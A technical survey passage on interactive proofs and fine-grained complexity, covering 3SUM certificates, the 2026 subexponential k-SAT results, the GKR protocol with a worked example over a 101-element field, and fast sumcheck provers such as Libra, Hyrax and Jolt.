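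Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski observed in *How Proofs Are Prepared at Camelot* (2016) that a group of ordinary machines can produce Williams's proofs together. Each machine evaluates the polynomial R at a few points. The values form a codeword of an error-correcting code, so a decoder can recover R even if some machines fail or return wrong values, and can identify those machines. For k-cliques, with k divisible by 6, they use about n^(ωk/6) machines that each take about n^(ωk/6) steps, and checking the proof takes about as many steps as one machine performs. With ω at most 9/4, both numbers are n^(3k/8). Together the machines do about n^(3k/4) steps, which matches the best counting algorithm, so preparing the proof adds almost no work to the computation.

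### Certificates without coins

Some of these problems have certificates that a verifier can check without randomness. Marco Carmosino, Jiawei Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Nondeterministic Extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, found one for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given integers add up to zero. If such a triple exists, it serves as the certificate, but it is less obvious how to certify that none exists.

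The prover sends a prime p of size about n^1.5 and a list of all triples whose sum is divisible by p. The verifier checks that the listed triples are distinct and that none of them adds up to exactly zero. To confirm that the list is complete, it uses fast polynomial multiplication to count the triples with sums divisible by p, which takes about p steps, and compares the count with the length of the list. Any triple that adds up to zero would be on the complete list, so if the checks pass, no such triple exists.

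A suitable prime exists because a nonzero sum of polynomial size has only O(log n) prime factors. There are n³ triples, so among the first n^1.5 primes, some prime divides at most about n^1.5 log n of the nonzero sums. The check takes about n^1.5 steps, or about a billion for a million integers, while comparing all pairs takes about a trillion. Carmosino and colleagues also gave certificates for all-pairs shortest paths that take at most n^2.94 steps to check.

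Carmosino and colleagues used these certificates to argue about which problems could explain the hardness of others. A k-CNF formula has at most k variables per clause, and k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT on n variables takes more than 2^((1−ε)n) steps. They proposed a nondeterministic version, NSETH, under which checking a certificate that a k-CNF formula is unsatisfiable would also take that long if the verifier tosses no coins. (Williams's proof had already refuted the version with coins.) If a deterministic reduction from k-SAT showed that 3SUM needs quadratic time, it would turn the short certificates for 3SUM into short certificates of unsatisfiability for k-CNF formulas. Under NSETH, therefore, no such reduction could exist.

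### The hypotheses that fell in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic models independently refuted both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which stated that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some δ > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that both algorithms count the solutions of a k-CNF formula, for any fixed k, in 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input and that the result has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI's result also has a Lean proof, for a slightly weaker bound that is still subexponential.

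NSETH is also false, because a verifier that runs one of these algorithms needs no certificate. Solving k-CNF formulas is now asymptotically faster than checking Williams's proof, which takes 2^(n/2) steps. Sumcheck still has an advantage because its verifier takes only polynomial time, but its prover adds up 2^n terms, which is no longer polynomial in the running time of the best known algorithm. By that standard, sumcheck is not doubly efficient. The prover and verifier could regain double efficiency by switching to a general-purpose protocol built around the new algorithm.

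None of this affects formulas of practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's main text tries every assignment if the formula has fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does the same for formulas with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a limit far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 2^266).

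An algorithm that avoids exhaustive search may be faster than it only on very large inputs. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traces the constants in the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees a running time below 2^n only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best older ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm is faster only above about 2^33858 clauses, which Majdoddin's improvements reduce to about 2^420. For general 3-SAT, the improved crossover point is an estimated 2^(8.6·10^9) variables. Better constants can't make the method practical, because Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm of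 the same general design can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The older algorithms therefore remain the fastest on any formula that a computer can store. For k-SAT with large k, they take close to 2^n steps, while Williams's check takes 2^(n/2).

The gap also remains in theory for formulas whose clauses can have any length. Brunner and colleagues note that the new algorithms leave open whether solving such formulas takes about 2^n steps, and Williams's proof works for these formulas unchanged.

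The conjectures about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths were refuted in the same month. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented algorithms that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. The conjectured minimums were n² and n³, up to smaller factors. Claude discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. The savings are small. For a billion integers, the 3SUM algorithm saves a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1.017, before counting constants. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, then found a simpler algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to sums of any odd number k of integers, where it takes slightly less than n^((k+1)/2) steps.

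Checking an answer to 3SUM or all-pairs distances is much faster than computing it with the best known algorithm. The 3SUM certificate takes n^1.5 steps to check. *Improved Merlin–Arthur Protocols for Central Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity* (Shyan Akmal and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the verifier can toss coins, a single message from the prover is enough to check 3SUM in near-linear time and all-pairs distances in n² time.

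The orthogonal vectors conjecture has not been refuted. It states that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps, for a fixed ε > 0, on all inputs whose vectors have length O(log n). SETH used to support it, because splitting assignments into halves turns a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors into a fast algorithm for k-SAT. The reduction goes only one way, so the new k-SAT algorithms do not solve orthogonal vectors any faster. But the conjecture has lost much of its support. Fischer also refuted the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which had supported it for longer vectors. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes a new assumption to replace SETH, but researchers have not spent decades trying to refute it. The best unconditional evidence covers only circuits of fixed depth, which Chukhin proved need at least n^(2−ε) gates when the vectors have polylogarithmic length.

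The table lists the time to solve each problem and the time to check a proof, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. In the last two rows, n is the number of variables, and the exponential bounds also omit factors polynomial in the size of the formula.

| Problem | Fastest known algorithm | Checking one message | Checking by sumcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting triangles | n^2.25 | n² | n² |
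| Counting 6-cliques | n^4.5 | n^2.25 | n² |
| Orthogonal vectors | about n² | n | n |
| 3SUM | n^1.9992 | n | n |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n^2.9995 | n² | n² |
| Counting solutions of k-CNF formulas | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n/2) | polynomial |
| Counting solutions of any CNF formula | about 2^n | 2^(n/2) | polynomial |

### Proofs of useful work

A gap between solving and checking can be useful in its own right. In a proof of work, a computer shows that it has used a certain amount of computing time, usually by solving a puzzle that has no other purpose. Bitcoin uses such puzzles to decide who may add the next block to its ledger. *Proofs of Useful Work* (Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen and colleagues, 2017) proposed puzzles whose answers help solve a problem that someone actually has.

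Suppose a client wants to count the orthogonal pairs in two lists of n vectors. The count is the sum of P(x) over the vectors x in A, which is a polynomial f of degree 2d in the bits of the input. The client draws a random line through its input, in the space of all possible inputs over the field, and picks 2d + 1 other points on the line. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so it can serve as a puzzle. On the line, f is a polynomial of degree at most 2d in one variable, so the client can compute the value at its own input from the 2d + 1 answers. Evaluating f at one point takes about n² steps by the direct method, but a proof like Williams's lets the client check the answer in about n steps.

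The same argument shows that the puzzles are hard. If someone could evaluate f at random points in n^(2−ε) steps, they could use the line to solve every instance of orthogonal vectors about as fast. The guarantee therefore depends on the orthogonal vectors conjecture and still held after October 2026. Ball and colleagues also designed puzzles based on 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, but those puzzles no longer have proofs of hardness. They may still be hard, because a fast algorithm for 3SUM does not by itself evaluate the corresponding polynomial at random points.

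## The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol for shallow circuits

Each proof in the previous section starts from a formula for one problem. The 2008 protocol of Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, usually called GKR, starts from any circuit that a small program can generate. The verifier's work depends mainly on the circuit's depth, so the protocol is useful for circuits that are large but shallow.

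The theorem concerns a set of inputs decided by log-space uniform Boolean circuits of depth D. Every such set has a public-coin interactive proof with these properties:

- The honest prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- The verifier takes n + D steps, up to a power of log(size), and uses O(log(size)) memory.
- The parties exchange D bits, up to a power of log(size).
- The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2. A larger field or repetition makes this error as small as desired.

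In the main theorem of the full version, Goldwasser and colleagues state a looser bound on the verifier's running time, n times a polynomial in D and log(size), but they obtain the bound above in the proof.

### Following one wire

A simpler idea is to follow the circuit's wires. The prover gives the values of the output gate and the two gates that feed it, and the verifier checks that they are consistent. The verifier could then ask for the inputs of those two gates, and so on down to the circuit's inputs, which it knows. This catches every false claim, but the number of questions doubles with each layer.

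*Computational Efficiency and Delegation* (Vasudevan, 2021) describes a version that reduces the verifier's work by having it toss a coin at each gate and follow only one of the two wires. The verifier then does a constant number of operations per layer, but a cheating prover almost always passes.

Suppose all the gates are additions, and the prover claims 11 for an output whose true value is 10. It can report the true value of one gate feeding the output and add 1 to the value of the other. Half the time, the verifier follows the wire to the true value, and the prover can be honest from then on. Otherwise, the prover repeats this one layer down. The verifier catches the prover only if it follows the false value at all D steps, so the false claim goes undetected with probability 1 − 2^(−D).

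Repeating the check doesn't help much, because the verifier would need about 2^D repetitions for a circuit of depth D. With a million inputs, a circuit of depth 400, which is about (log n)², still counts as shallow, but 2^400 repetitions are infeasible.

As Jin explains, GKR still makes one random check per layer, but it checks an encoding of the layer called the low-degree extension. A single false gate value among a million true ones is easy to miss in the layer itself, but it changes the extension at almost every point.

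### Relating one layer to the next

The circuit's layers run from the output at layer 0 down to the inputs at layer D, and each gate takes its inputs only from the layer directly below. Adding gates that copy values puts any circuit in this form and at most squares its size. Each gate adds or multiplies two field elements, which is enough to express AND, OR and NOT if constants are available.

Label the gates in each layer with k bits, so that a layer has up to 2^k gates. Let V_i(a) be the value of gate a in layer i, and let Ṽ_i be the multilinear extension of this table. Two more tables describe the wiring. The entry add_i(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a in layer i adds gates b and c in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The table mult_i does the same for multiplication. Their multilinear extensions, Ã_i and M̃_i, are the wiring polynomials. For every point z,

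Ṽ_i(z) = Σ_(b,c) [ Ã_i(z, b, c) · (Ṽ_(i+1)(b) + Ṽ_(i+1)(c)) + M̃_i(z, b, c) · Ṽ_(i+1)(b) · Ṽ_(i+1)(c) ],

where b and c range over all k-bit labels.

If z is the label of an actual gate, only one pair (b, c) contributes to the sum, and its term is the gate's value. Both sides are multilinear in z, and multilinear polynomials that agree at all 0/1 points are identical, so the equation holds at every point of the field. If all the gates are NAND gates, as in the versions of Goldreich and Jin, one wiring polynomial is enough, and it multiplies 1 − Ṽ_(i+1)(b) · Ṽ_(i+1)(c).

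### One phase of the protocol

The protocol has one phase for each layer. Each phase starts with a claim that Ṽ_i(z) = r and replaces it with a similar claim about layer i + 1.

1. The parties run sumcheck on the equation above. The sum has 2k variables and degree at most 2 in each. At the end, the verifier has two random points, b\* and c\*, and a value that the expression in brackets must take there.
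2. To compute that expression, the verifier needs the wiring polynomials at (z, b\*, c\*), as well as Ṽ_(i+1)(b\*) and Ṽ_(i+1)(c\*). It can't compute the last two without evaluating the circuit, so it has to ask the prover.
3. Let ℓ(t) = (1 − t)b\* + t·c\* be the line through the two points. The prover sends a polynomial q of degree at most k and claims that q(t) = Ṽ_(i+1)(ℓ(t)). The verifier uses q(0) and q(1) as the two missing values and completes the sumcheck.
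4. The verifier picks a random field element t\*. The claim for the next phase is that Ṽ_(i+1)(ℓ(t\*)) = q(t\*).

Without the line, each claim would lead to two claims about the layer below, giving 2^D claims after D layers. Jin notes that this way of merging two claims was already common in work on PCPs.

After D phases, the remaining claim is about a single value of the input's extension. The verifier computes this value itself in near-linear time, which is usually its largest computation.

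For a circuit of 40 layers with 2^20 gates each, about 42 million gates in total, each phase has 40 rounds of sumcheck. In each phase, the prover sends three field elements per round and 21 more to describe q, for a total of 5,640 elements over the whole protocol, or about 45 kilobytes if each takes eight bytes.

In GKR, the prover has to justify each value with a claim about the layer below, until the verifier can check the last claim against the input. The prover does not have to fix the encoded computation in advance, as it would with a PCP. Working layer by layer also saves the prover work, since earlier interactive proofs turned the whole computation into a single algebraic expression.

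### A worked circuit

Take a circuit over the field of 101 elements with the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 5, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the middle layer, gate 0 multiplies the first two inputs to get 3, and gate 1 adds the last two to get 7. The output gate multiplies these results to get 21. The extensions are

Ṽ_1(x) = 3 + 4x and Ṽ_2(x1, x2) = 1 + x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x2.

There is only one output gate, so it needs no label. It multiplies gates 0 and 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − b)c, and the prover's claim becomes

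21 = Σ (1 − b) · c · Ṽ_1(b) · Ṽ_1(c), over b and c in {0, 1}.

The prover sends −28X² + 7X + 21. Its values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 0, as required. At the verifier's challenge, 2, it equals −77, which is 24 modulo 101. The prover then sends −44Y² − 33Y. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to −77, and at the challenge 5 it equals 48 modulo 101.

The line from 2 to 5 is ℓ(t) = 2 + 3t, and the prover sends q(t) = 11 + 12t. The verifier takes q(0) = 11 and q(1) = 23 as the values of Ṽ_1(2) and Ṽ_1(5). The wiring polynomial equals −5 at this point, so the verifier checks that −5 · 11 · 23 ≡ 48 (mod 101), which holds. The verifier then picks t\* = 2, so the new claim is that Ṽ_1(8) = 35.

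No gate has the label 8, but the wiring polynomials of the middle layer are still defined there:

M̃_1(a, b, c) = (1 − a)(1 − b1)(1 − b2)(1 − c1)c2 and Ã_1(a, b, c) = a·b1(1 − b2)c1·c2.

At a = 8, the factors 1 − a and a are −7 and 8, so the claim combines both gates in the layer as −7 · 3 + 8 · 7 = 35. Sumcheck now takes four rounds, one for each bit of the two input labels. The table gives all numbers modulo 101.

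| Variable | Polynomial sent | Values at 0 and 1 | Required sum | Challenge | Value at the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 29X² + 48X + 80 | 80, 56 | 35 | 3 | 81 |
| b2 | 74X² + 47X + 81 | 81, 0 | 81 | 2 | 67 |
| c1 | 41X² + 91X + 18 | 18, 49 | 67 | 4 | 28 |
| c2 | 23X² + 5X | 0, 28 | 28 | 6 | 50 |

The two random points are (3, 2) and (4, 6). The prover claims that Ṽ_2 restricted to the line through them is q(t) = 4t² + 23t + 14, so q(0) = 14 and q(1) = 41 are the claimed values at the two points. The verifier evaluates the wiring polynomials, getting 50 for multiplication and 30 for addition, and confirms that 50 · 14 · 41 + 30 · (14 + 41) is 50 modulo 101.

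The verifier then picks t\* = 2, which gives the point (5, 10) and the claimed value 76. Since this is the input layer, the verifier can compute the true value, 1 + 5 + 20 + 50 = 76, and it accepts.

For three gates, this is far more work than evaluating the circuit, but the number of rounds grows only with the length of the labels. A layer that takes its inputs from a million gates needs 40 rounds, compared with four here.

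### Soundness

Suppose the prover claims that the output is 22. It can pass the first-phase sumcheck by sending −28X² + 6X + 22 and then −44Y² − 34Y. At the same challenges, 2 and 5, the verifier now requires 43 instead of 48. The prover can produce 43 by giving the true value 11 for Ṽ_1(2) and the false value 69 for Ṽ_1(5).

It then has to send q(t) = 11 + 58t, which agrees with the honest polynomial 11 + 12t only at t = 0. At t\* = 2, this commits it to the claim that Ṽ_1(8) = 26, when the true value is 35, so the second phase also starts with a false claim.

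The general proof adds up the chances of escape. Suppose the claim about the output is false but the verifier accepts. The last claim, about the input, must be true, because the verifier computed that value itself. In at least one phase, therefore, the claim at the start was false and the claim at the end was true. This can happen in two ways:

- The values q(0) and q(1) are both correct. Then the prover got a false sum through sumcheck, which has 2k variables of degree at most 2. The probability is at most 4k/|F|.
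- At least one of the two values is wrong. Then q differs from the true polynomial on the line. Both have degree at most k, so they agree at the random t\* with probability at most k/|F|.

The error is at most 5k/|F| per phase and 5kD/|F| for the whole protocol. In the worked circuit, the phases contribute 5/101 and 10/101, for a total of about 15 percent. For the circuit with 40 layers of 2^20 gates, a field of about 2^61 elements reduces the bound to less than one in 500 trillion.

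Goldwasser and colleagues have a factor of 7 instead of 5 because their sum also runs over the labels of the upper gate. The extra variables let them use any low-degree wiring polynomial with the right values at actual gates, even if it isn't multilinear.

### Who evaluates the wiring polynomials

In the worked circuit, the wiring polynomials were short formulas. For an arbitrary circuit, a layer's wiring tables have one nonzero entry per gate, so computing their extensions directly takes at least one step per gate, and the verifier could evaluate the circuit itself in that time.

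Some circuits are regular enough to avoid this. In a binary tree of additions, for example, the gate with label a adds the gates whose labels are a followed by 0 and a followed by 1. If a has j bits, the wiring polynomial is

(1 − b_(j+1)) · c_(j+1) · Π_i [ a_i·b_i·c_i + (1 − a_i)(1 − b_i)(1 − c_i) ], for i from 1 to j.

With a million inputs, this product has about 20 factors.

Goldwasser and colleagues first found equally convenient circuits for every computation that uses logarithmic memory. A machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations. Let B be a table with B(u, v) = 1 if the machine can get from configuration u to configuration v in at most one step. Squaring B gives a table that covers twice as many steps, in which entry (u, v) is 1 if B(u, w) and B(w, v) are both 1 for some w. If the machine runs for at most T steps, then after about log T squarings a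 single entry shows whether it gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one.

In the circuit for this calculation, the gate labelled (u, v, w) multiplies the entries (u, w) and (w, v). A small formula can test whether a wire is in the right place just by comparing parts of labels, and the verifier evaluates the formula's algebraic counterpart in polylogarithmic time.

For other log-space uniform circuits, the wiring may be harder to test, but computing a value of the wiring polynomial needs only logarithmic memory. The prover can therefore send the value and prove it correct with the protocol for log-space computations. The verifier needs at most 2D such values, and checking each one takes polylogarithmic time.

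Goldreich replaces these side proofs with a single larger circuit, which first constructs the original circuit by repeated squaring and then evaluates it on the input. The wiring of the larger circuit is so regular that the verifier can evaluate its wiring polynomial without help. The change causes a polylogarithmic increase in depth. According to Jin, no one knows how to do the same for circuits that a polynomial-time program generates.

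If no small program generates the circuit, the verifier has to read all of it, but it can do so before the input arrives. The points at which it needs the wiring polynomials depend only on its own coin tosses, so it can toss the coins in advance, compute the O(D) values it will need, and store both. This preprocessing takes time polynomial in the circuit's size, but the stored data have size polynomial in only D and log(size), and the later interaction is as fast as in the uniform case.

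The verifier can use the stored data only once, because the prover learns the random challenges during the conversation and could cheat at sumcheck if they were reused. Preprocessing therefore doesn't reduce the verifier's total work below that of evaluating the circuit. It helps a verifier that has time beforehand but needs a quick answer once it has the input.

### What the theorem covers

The class NC contains the problems that have circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, such as sorting, multiplying matrices and computing determinants. For log-space uniform NC, the verifier runs in near-linear time, the prover runs in polynomial time, and the communication is polylogarithmic. Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had already designed proofs for NC with verifiers that use little memory, but their honest prover needed more than polynomial time.

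The repeated-squaring circuit also handles nondeterministic machines, because a table entry is 1 if some sequence of guesses leads from the first configuration to the second. For example, a prover can show that a directed graph has no route from one vertex to another, even though that claim has no obvious certificate.

For a machine with memory S, the table has 2^(O(S)) rows. The circuit has size 2^(O(S)) and depth O(S log T), since each squaring takes an OR over all possible middle configurations. The prover therefore runs in time polynomial in T · 2^S, and the verifier's running time is n times a polynomial in S. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues give 2^(O(S)) as the verifier's running time, but in the original corollary it is the prover's running time.

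When the memory S is O(log n), the prover runs in polynomial time, unlike the prover in the original proofs of IP = PSPACE. For larger S, the prover's running time is still exponential in S.

The theorem also implies that every problem in P has a public-coin proof whose verifier runs in polynomial time with logarithmic memory. This is because every such problem has log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size, and the verifier stores only the layer number, one point and one claimed value between phases. Earlier work had shown that no problem outside P has such a proof, so the theorem settled which problems do. But the circuits may be deep, and the verifier may then take longer than the computation itself.

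### Why depth is the bottleneck

The verifier's running time is at least D because it must take part in every phase. Chen and colleagues point out that when GKR is applied directly to a computation of T steps, the verifier's running time grows in proportion to T.

The protocol saves the verifier no work on a program that starts with a number x and replaces it with x² + 1, modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, about a billion (2^30) times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, and there is no known shortcut. The obvious circuit over the field of integers modulo this prime has one multiplication and one addition per step, so its depth is about two billion. The verifier must perform at least one field operation per layer, and running the program directly takes only about two billion operations.

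Repeated squaring gives a much shallower circuit for the same program. The circuit fills in a table that shows which number follows which, then squares the table thirty times. The squarings take fewer than 2,000 layers, which the verifier could easily check. But the table has nearly 2^61 rows, and each squaring involves about 2^183 products, or more than 10^55. No prover could evaluate that circuit, although the program needs to remember only the current number and a step counter.

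## Reducing the prover's work in practice

The GKR theorem guarantees that the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size, but that can still be very long. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, wrote that a direct implementation would take time at least cubic in the circuit's size. This is because the original sum for each layer runs over the label of one gate and the labels of its two possible inputs. For a layer of a million gates above another layer of a million, the sum has 10^18 terms, while evaluating the layer takes a million operations.

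Between 2011 and 2019, researchers reduced the prover's work to a constant number of operations per gate. Sumcheck can now check ordinary compiled programs, although proving a run still takes thousands of times more work than the run itself.

### Skipping the zero terms

Almost all of the 10^18 terms are zero, because a wiring table has only one nonzero entry per gate. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) presents a prover that goes through the gates instead of the terms. Each gate contributes to exactly one term in each round of sumcheck, so the prover needs one pass over the gates per round. The number of rounds is proportional to log(size), so the total time is proportional to size × log(size).

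The verifier does not have to store its input. If it tosses its coins in advance, it can determine the one point at which it will need the input's extension. It keeps this point secret from the prover and computes the extension's value there as a running total, adding each input entry's contribution as the entry arrives. A retailer could do this while uploading its transactions to a cloud service and store only a few numbers.

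Cormode and colleagues did not consider their general-purpose prover practical for everyday use. A large part of the problem was the logarithmic factor in its running time, which makes the prover well over ten times slower for a circuit of a few million gates.

### Folding a table

The logarithm comes from revisiting every gate in every round. If the prover has all the values it must add up in one table, it can shrink the table after each round instead. A multilinear polynomial is linear in its first variable, so when the verifier sends the challenge r, the prover can merge the two entries that differ only in that variable:

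new entry = (entry at 0) + r · (entry at 1 − entry at 0).

The polynomial x1·x2 + 2·x2·x3 + x3 from the earlier sumcheck example, over the field of 101 elements, has the eight values in the first table below, listed in the order 000, 001, …, 111. In each round, the prover has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the sums of the two halves of that round's table.

| Round | Table | Sum of first half | Sum of second half | Challenge |
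|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 1, 1, 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 5, 8 | 1 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 35, 50 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| End | 84 | | | |

The last entry is the value at (5, 7, 10), which the verifier computes itself. The folds take 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 multiplications, and the folds and half-sums together take 22 additions and subtractions. Simply adding up the eight values takes 7 additions. For a table of N values, the prover needs N − 1 multiplications and fewer than 4N additions and subtractions.

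For a sum of products, the prover computes one more value per round for each extra factor. Suppose the prover wants to prove the sum of the squares of these eight values, which is 28. The first message now has degree 2, so the prover needs its value at 2 as well as at 0 and 1. It extends each pair of entries along a straight line to get 0, 1, 2 and 5, whose squares sum to 30. Together with the half-sums 10 and 18, which are the values at 0 and 1, this determines the message 2X² + 6X + 10. The prover then folds the table as before. In *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) trace this algorithm to papers from 2011 to 2013.

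### Regular circuits and matrix products

GKR's sum does not fit this method directly, because it runs over pairs of labels and a full table of pairs would be far too large. Thaler found a smaller sum for circuits with regular wiring. In a binary tree of multiplications, for example, gate a always multiplies the gates a0 and a1 below it, so the labels of the inputs need no variables of their own:

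Ṽ_i(z) = Σ_a χ_a(z) · Ṽ_(i+1)(a, 0) · Ṽ_(i+1)(a, 1).

The sum has one term per gate, and the prover can fold all three factors as tables, so its total time is proportional to the size of the circuit.

In Thaler's experiments with circuits for multiplying matrices and counting the distinct items in a data stream, the new prover was 200 to 250 times faster than the earlier one. It took less than ten times as long as a C++ program that evaluated the same circuit without proving anything. On a graphics processor (GPU), the prover ran about 30 times faster, so it finished sooner than the C++ program did on one processor core. But evaluating a circuit can be a slow way to solve a problem, so without a GPU the prover may take much more than ten times as long as the best ordinary program.

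For matrix multiplication, Thaler avoided the circuit altogether. If C = AB, then

C̃(x, y) = Σ_z Ã(x, z) · B̃(z, y),

where z runs over the labels of the n columns of A. The verifier picks random x and y, and the parties run sumcheck on this sum of only n terms. The prover can multiply the matrices with any algorithm it likes and then do about n² extra steps, mostly to compute the two tables of n entries. For n = 8,192, those tables take about 134 million multiplications, 1/4,096 of what the textbook product takes. Freivalds' check is just as cheap, but it needs the product itself. In Thaler's protocol, A, B and C can be intermediate results that the verifier never sees, since each ends up as a claim about one value of an extension.

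Many real computations apply the same irregular program to many pieces of data. For B copies of a circuit of size s, Thaler's prover takes about B · s · log s steps, and the verifier's preprocessing depends only on s.

### Linear time for every layered circuit

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Libra*, removed the condition on the wiring. Their prover splits the sumcheck for a layer into two halves. For multiplication gates, the sum over pairs (b, c) equals

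Σ_b Ṽ_(i+1)(b) · h(b), where h(b) = Σ_c M̃_i(z, b, c) · Ṽ_(i+1)(c).

The prover fills the table h in one pass over the gates. For each gate a that multiplies b and c, it adds χ_a(z) · V_(i+1)(c) to the entry h(b). In the first k rounds, the prover folds h together with the table of gate values. Once the challenges have fixed b, it makes a second pass over the gates to build a similar table for c. Each gate takes a constant number of operations, however irregular the wiring.

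In the circuit of the previous section, the claim about the middle layer at the label 8 gave the layer's two gates the weights −7 and 8. The first gate multiplies the inputs 1 and 3, so it contributes −7 · 3 = −21 to h(00). The second adds the inputs 2 and 5, so it contributes 8 to h(10) and 8 · 5 = 40 to a separate table of constants. The sum is 1 · (−21) + 2 · 8 + 40 = 35, the value that the prover had to defend. The direct method would have gone through 16 pairs of inputs.

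### Committing to a polynomial

So far the verifier has itself computed the last value, which is the extension of the input at a random point. It can't do this if part of the input is secret or too long to read. In that case, the prover can use a polynomial commitment, which lets it commit to a polynomial and later prove that the polynomial takes a given value at a given point (Cini, Malavolta and colleagues, 2024, *Polynomial Commitments from Lattices*). The prover commits to the extension of its private input before sumcheck starts and proves the value at the random point when sumcheck ends.

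In Hyrax, a 2018 system by Riad Wahby and colleagues, the prover arranges N values in a square matrix and sends a short commitment to each row. To evaluate the multilinear extension at a point, one multiplies the matrix by one vector of weights on the left and another on the right. The row commitments can be added, so the verifier uses the left-hand weights to combine them into a commitment to the weighted sum of the rows. In the simplest version, the prover sends this sum, and the verifier checks it against the combined commitment and applies the right-hand weights. For about a million values, the verifier handles 1,024 commitments and 1,024 numbers.

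As in Kilian's protocol, a prover could cheat if it found two different inputs with the same commitment. In Hyrax, this would require solving a problem about elliptic curves that cryptographers believe is hard. Adding the commitment thus turns the proof into an argument.

In return, the argument can handle computations that are too deep for GKR. Consider again the program that replaces x with x² + 1 about a billion times. The prover can commit to the whole list of intermediate values x_0, x_1, x_2, … and show by sumcheck that

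Σ_i χ_i(τ) · (x_(i+1) − x_i² − 1) = 0

for a random point τ that the verifier picks after the commitment. The sum is the value at τ of the extension of a table of errors. If even one step is wrong, this extension is not the zero polynomial, so it is almost never zero at τ. All the steps are checked at once, and sumcheck takes about 30 rounds instead of passing through two billion layers.

*Spartan* (Setty, 2019) used sumcheck in this way for general systems of quadratic equations. The verifier's work grows more slowly than the size of the system, even if the system is irregular, and no trusted party has to generate secret parameters beforehand. Libra needs such a setup once for each input size. Virgo, a 2020 system by Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues, avoids it by using a commitment built from hash functions and error-correcting codes.

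The commitment scheme largely determines the length of the proof. *Bolt* (Gurkan, Novakovic and Rothblum, 2026) describes a scheme that needs only about three field additions per value plus hashing, but its proofs are longer. *Lightning, Field-Agnostic Super-Efficient Polynomial Commitment Scheme* (Qu, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes one that commits to 2^28 values in 256 seconds, with proofs of 80 megabytes.

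### Proving ordinary programs

Jolt, an open-source system from the venture firm a16z crypto, proves that a program compiled for the RISC-V processor family ran correctly, so developers do not have to write circuits. Such systems are called zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, although not all of them hide the program's secret inputs, which is what "zero-knowledge" means.

Jolt's prover commits to a record of the program's execution and uses sumcheck to show that every step was carried out correctly. Jolt treats each instruction as a lookup in a table of all the instruction's possible results. For two 64-bit operands, the table has 2^128 entries, too many to write down, but the verifier needs only one value of the table's extension. For bitwise AND, the extension is Σ_i 2^i · x_i · y_i, which has 64 terms.

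In August 2025, a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* reported that Jolt proved more than a million processor cycles per second on a 32-core machine and more than 500,000 on a MacBook, with proofs of about 50 kilobytes. The prover used fewer than 100,000 cycles of its processor to prove each cycle, compared with about a million for rival systems.

Benchmarks in a rival's documentation provide a check on these figures. In July 2025, Starknet (2025) ran several systems on a 48-processor AMD EPYC server without GPUs, using a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. With 32,768 iterations, Jolt took 3.2 seconds and the next fastest system, S-two, took 13.2. With 131,072 iterations, Jolt took 9.2 seconds and S-two took 12.8. Three of the other systems also compressed their proofs, which makes them look slower. Jolt's verifier took 56 to 104 milliseconds on runs of 262,144 to about two million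 iterations, but Starknet reports that Jolt's prover failed with an error at four million.

Dao and colleagues give more detailed measurements from March 2026, on a MacBook Pro with an Apple M4 Max chip, 12 performance cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Proving about 4.2 million cycles took 9.8 seconds and used 5 gigabytes of memory, and proving 33.6 million took 51 seconds and used 28 gigabytes. A single core that executes four billion cycles per second would run the longer program in less than a hundredth of a second. By that estimate, proving takes about 6,000 times as long as running the program and, counting all 12 cores, about 73,000 times as much work.

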